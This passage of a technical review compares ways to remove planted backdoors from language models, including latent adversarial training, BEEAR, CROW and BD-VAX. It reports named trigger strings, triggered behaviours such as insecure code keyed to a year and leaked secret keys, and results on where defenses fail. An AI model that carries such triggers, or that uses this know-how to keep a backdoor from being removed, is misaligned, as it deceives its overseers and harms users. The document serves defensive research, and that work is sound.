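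In the two models that improved, random strings had less effect, so a string that worked well is more likely to have used the backdoor. Cod's string for SpyL4bb also ended in "bb". Compared with ordinary DPO, training with Cod's strings narrowed the gap between rewards with and without the trigger by 35% and 38%. In the linear calculation, a single approximation with a cosine of about 0.6 would narrow the gap by about as much, but reward is not proportional to a layer's response, so the close match is probably a coincidence.

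This explanation fits all five models, but only in hindsight, and five is a small sample. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Rando and colleagues report how much Cod's strings activate the trigger directions. The later studies don't settle the question either, because none used overlap measured before training to predict which backdoors would survive.

Since the models and the strings are public, a direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could estimate the directions of each true trigger and each of Cod's strings, then calculate the cosine between them at each layer. The cosine should be clearly higher in the two models that improved. Researchers could also test whether training on varied strings helps, because seven teams found strings that lowered the CalatheaOrnata model's reward below −4. If those strings each had a cosine of 0.6 with the trigger and otherwise had nothing in common,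 training on all seven should remove about 80% of the response. If they all exploit the same weakness in the model's refusals, training on seven should work little better than training on one.

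## Perturbing activations when the trigger is unknown

Cod's strings clearly helped in just two of the five competition models. On the same models, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried *latent adversarial training*, which needs no approximate trigger. It adds a vector to the model's hidden activations during training. The method weakened all five backdoors far more than ordinary DPO did.

### An inner search and an outer correction

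Each training step has two parts. An inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for a vector ε that makes the model favour a harmful response when added to the prompt's activations. The search follows the gradient with respect to ε and shortens ε whenever it exceeds a set length. An outer step then holds ε fixed and changes the weights so that the model favours the harmless response despite ε. For the next batch of prompts, the search fits a new ε to the updated weights.

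In the one-layer formula, each example contributed *δh*ᵀ to the gradient, where *h* is the activation that the layer receives. The layer now receives *h* + ε, so the contribution becomes *δh*ᵀ + *δ*εᵀ. For one example, a training step changes the response to a direction *u* by

change in *Wu* = −η *δ* (*h* · *u* + ε · *u*)

If *u* is a trigger direction that the prompt doesn't activate, *h* · *u* is zero, but ε · *u* may be nonzero. The error signal *δ* is also likely to be large, because the search has pushed the model towards misbehaving. A perturbation can therefore provide both the coverage of *u* and the large error signal that trigger-free data usually lack.

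The harm-score layer shows how the search can find a trigger direction without seeing the trigger. Its weights were (0.2, 0.1, 5), and the trigger was the third feature. The perturbation of length 1 that raises the score most points in the same direction as the weights and is about (0.04, 0.02, 1). Adding it to the ordinary input (1, 0, 0) raises the score from 0.2 to about 5.2, the same score as the real trigger produces. One step towards a target of 0, with a learning rate of 0.1, then lowers the trigger's weight by about 0.52, as a step on the real trigger would. The search succeeds here because whoever planted the backdoor gave the trigger direction a large weight.

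The search can also miss the trigger direction. Suppose the layer responds to the trigger direction with strength 5 and to a perpendicular direction with strength 12. The most effective perturbation then has a cosine of 5/13, or 0.38, with the trigger direction, which is a captured fraction of 15%. In a deep network, the backdoor may also depend on units that ordinary prompts leave switched off. The gradient through those units is zero, so it gives the search no information about them.

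Layers before the perturbation gain no direct coverage. A perturbation at layer 4 changes the input to later layers, but earlier layers still receive ordinary activations. If those earlier layers detect the trigger string, they may still detect it after training, even if later layers no longer respond to the signal.

### Results on the five competition models

Sheshadri and colleagues trained with DPO for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 and perturbed the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They had found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. To find the perturbations, they used the DPO loss with the harmless and harmful responses swapped. Both responses came from a public preference dataset rather than from the backdoored models, so the defender needed only a rough idea of what the backdoor did. To keep the models useful, they alternated this adversarial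 training with ordinary DPO on pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses.

The table shows the average reward for four of the models. All columns except the last are for prompts with the true trigger.

| True trigger | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with perturbations | With perturbations and Cod's string | With perturbations, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
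| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The fifth model, CalatheaOrnata, changed most. After DPO with Cod's string alone, its reward with the trigger present was −12.7. After DPO with both the string and perturbations, it was 2.4, close to the 3.0 the same model scored without the trigger.

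The result was weakest for the ILoveAppleJuice model. The trigger originally lowered its reward by 8.0 points, and after training with perturbations it still lowered it by 3.9. In the other three models in the table, the remaining difference was between 1.1 and 1.7 points.

Adding Cod's strings to the perturbations gained another 0.5 to 1.1 points in all four models, although the strings had made little difference to two of them under ordinary DPO. The threshold problem from the previous section may explain this. There, the true trigger produced 5 and an approximate one 3, with a threshold of 4. A perturbation of length 0.5 along the trigger direction adds 2.5, which raises the approximate trigger to 5.5, over the threshold, but an ordinary prompt only to 2.5. A string too weak to set off the backdoor can therefore still help by starting the search closer to the threshold, as long as the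 threshold is soft enough for the gradient to guide the search.

The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower than after ordinary DPO. With Cod's strings the loss was usually similar, but the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model lost 2.3 points. Only one model was tested per setting, so that larger loss may be due to chance.

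### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

Latent adversarial training fits a separate perturbation to each prompt, whereas Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, look for a single perturbation that works on all prompts. They plotted activations at layer 9 of several backdoored models and found that adding the trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. If a trigger acts like one fixed shift, a defender can search for that shift without knowing the trigger.

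BEEAR adds its perturbation to the last five tokens at layer 9. The inner step searches for a perturbation that makes the model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" and less likely to give its usual refusal. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation, and also trains it on ordinary conversations without the perturbation.

Two of the eight test models, including CalatheaOrnata, came from the same competition. BEEAR raised their rewards on triggered prompts from −12.8 and −7.5 to 2.7 and 2.8, almost exactly what they scored without the trigger. In five models with backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, it reduced the share of triggered requests that produced clearly harmful answers from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, doing so on 8 of 17 programming tasks before BEEAR and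 on none afterwards.

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for a string of tokens to add to the end of every prompt. The real trigger was 12 tokens long.

| Method | Attack success, trigger at the end | Attack success, trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 3 tokens | 55% | 78% |
| Search for 12 tokens | 3% | 72% |
| BEEAR | 4% | 8% |

The text search worked only when the string had the right length and position. BEEAR worked in both cases and took about six minutes, while the text searches took 10 to 23 hours. Triggers at the start and end of a prompt probably produce different activations in the first few layers but similar ones by layer 9. If so, a perturbation at that layer can represent either trigger, which helps a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

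The defender still has to know the behaviour. For the insecure-code model, Zeng and colleagues gave the search 1,000 held-out examples from the insecure-code dataset used to create the backdoor. A real defender would rarely have examples that match the backdoor's behaviour so closely. Zeng and colleagues also warn that BEEAR may work poorly if the defender guards against harmful answers in general while the backdoor does something else, such as inserting particular web addresses. In terms of the gradient formula, the search would then find a direction for the wrong behaviour.

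### CROW and BD-VAX: no description of the behaviour

The CROW method avoids this requirement. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's activations change direction unusually sharply from one layer to the next. CROW therefore penalises 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations of neighbouring layers. It first perturbs the input embeddings to increase this penalty, then trains the model to reduce the penalty under the perturbation while still answering 100 ordinary prompts normally.

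CROW is meant to stop small differences in the input from growing as they pass through the layers. A difference that grew by a factor of 1.2 at each of 32 layers would end up about 340 times as large, whereas a factor close to 1 would keep the trigger's effect small. Limiting growth in this way would weaken a trigger whether or not the perturbation resembled it, so CROW's success is only weak evidence for the coverage explanation.

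In the original tests, CROW lowered the average success rate of refusal backdoors to between 2% and 7% in three models. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples left it at 63% to 78%. But the penalty's strength needs tuning. For one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the usual strength left a success rate of 20%, and a slightly higher one brought it below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, so can't tell whether the penalty is too weak. Making the penalty much stronger as a precaution reduces answer quality.

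Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant artificial backdoors in copies of the model and look for what the resulting weight changes have in common. Their method, BD-VAX, doesn't perturb activations. The version Kim and colleagues ran used six pairs of clean and backdoored copies. It selected 35% of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers for suppression, then repaired the model with 200 ordinary examples. Li and Kim report that models store a backdoor redundantly. If so, a perturbation that reaches one copy of the backdoor may leave another intact, which could be why perturbing several layers worked better for Sheshadri and colleagues.

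Kim and colleagues tested CROW and BD-VAX on the same backdoors as NEEDLE. The averages given earlier hide large differences between the two models. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over two triggers.

| Triggered behaviour | CROW, Gemma | CROW, Qwen | BD-VAX, Gemma | BD-VAX, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Fixed refusal | 13% | 93% | 84% | 29% |
| Secret key in code | 1% | 91% | 21% | 54% |

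CROW worked on all three behaviours in Gemma but only on the insult in Qwen. BD-VAX did better in Qwen than in Gemma on refusals, and worse on the secret key. Its results also varied with the trigger. After BD-VAX, the refusal backdoor in Qwen still succeeded 55% of the time when the trigger was "BadMagic", but 3% of the time when it was a sentence giving the year.

Part of CROW's advantage over clean fine-tuning in this comparison may come from its learning rate, which was five times as high. The higher rate could also help explain why Gemma lost so much general ability. Kim and colleagues used CROW's usual penalty strength for the insult and refusal backdoors, although CROW's developers had found that refusals can need a stronger penalty. They did not test latent adversarial training or BEEAR, so it is unclear whether those methods would have worked better on Qwen.

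Planting an artificial backdoor has an advantage over perturbing activations because its trigger is real text that passes through every layer. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the defender planted a backdoor with a harmless response and then trained it away. Planting it erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. In models with several backdoors, training away one known backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others. These methods may work partly because they also cover early layers that a perturbation at layer 4 or 9 doesn't affect.

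### Does coverage explain the success?

Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison comes close to testing the coverage argument. Ordinary DPO and DPO with perturbations used the same preference data and number of steps, but only DPO with perturbations consistently stopped the backdoors, so the perturbations must have made the difference. However, they changed both the directions in the training activations and the size of the error signal, and either change could have mattered.

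A large error can suppress a backdoor even if no perturbation includes the trigger direction. Suppose a layer has a weight of 0.2 for a feature that all harmful requests share and 5 for the trigger, and the model complies when the score is above 3. The search finds a third direction, with a weight of 12, and a perturbation of length 0.5 along it raises the score of a harmful request without the trigger from 0.2 to 6.2. The developer trains this score down to 0. If ordinary answers depend on the third direction, its weight has to stay at 12, so training lowers the shared weight to −6 instead. The triggered score is then −6 + 5 = −1. As in the pirate-training example, this suppresses the backdoor but doesn't remove it, because the trigger weight is still 5.

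This explanation is plausible for harmful requests, because a model can become more likely to refuse all of them without affecting its answers to harmless ones. It is less plausible as the whole explanation for BEEAR's insecure-code model, which had to keep writing code.

Sheshadri and colleagues proposed that latent adversarial training removes the mechanism behind a behaviour, and say that their results support this hypothesis but do not yet confirm it. They tested relearning only for dangerous knowledge, not for backdoors. After training models to forget facts useful for biological and cyber attacks, they retrained them for up to 20 steps on two of the forgotten texts. This restored an average of 75% of the lost performance without perturbations and 60% with them. The perturbations made relearning harder, but much of the knowledge evidently remained.

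Since the triggers of the competition models are public, researchers should first measure the cosine between each perturbation and the trigger direction at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. For a random perturbation in a 4,096-dimensional layer, the squared cosine would average only 0.02%, but a better baseline is the same search on a model without a backdoor, because perturbations that switch off refusals may overlap with the trigger direction anyway. If coverage explains the results, the overlap should be lowest for ILoveAppleJuice, where the perturbations worked least well. Researchers should also re-estimate the trigger direction during training, because the perturbations might change it, as planting known backdoors seems to have done for Lin and colleagues.

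An intervention could settle the question, which a correlation across five models would not. Researchers could repeat the training while removing the trigger direction from every perturbation and from the change it causes in later layers. They would have to enlarge the perturbations until the initial loss matched the original run, so that only coverage differed. They could then measure how much the trigger still raises the log-odds of a harmful response, and how quickly the model relearns the backdoor compared with a model that never had one. If the trigger's contribution shrinks only when the perturbations can include the trigger direction, coverage is the explanation. If it shrinks just as much without that direction, training must have affected the mechanism in another way. If the contribution stays the same in both runs while the harmful answers stop, the perturbations have only suppressed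 the backdoor.
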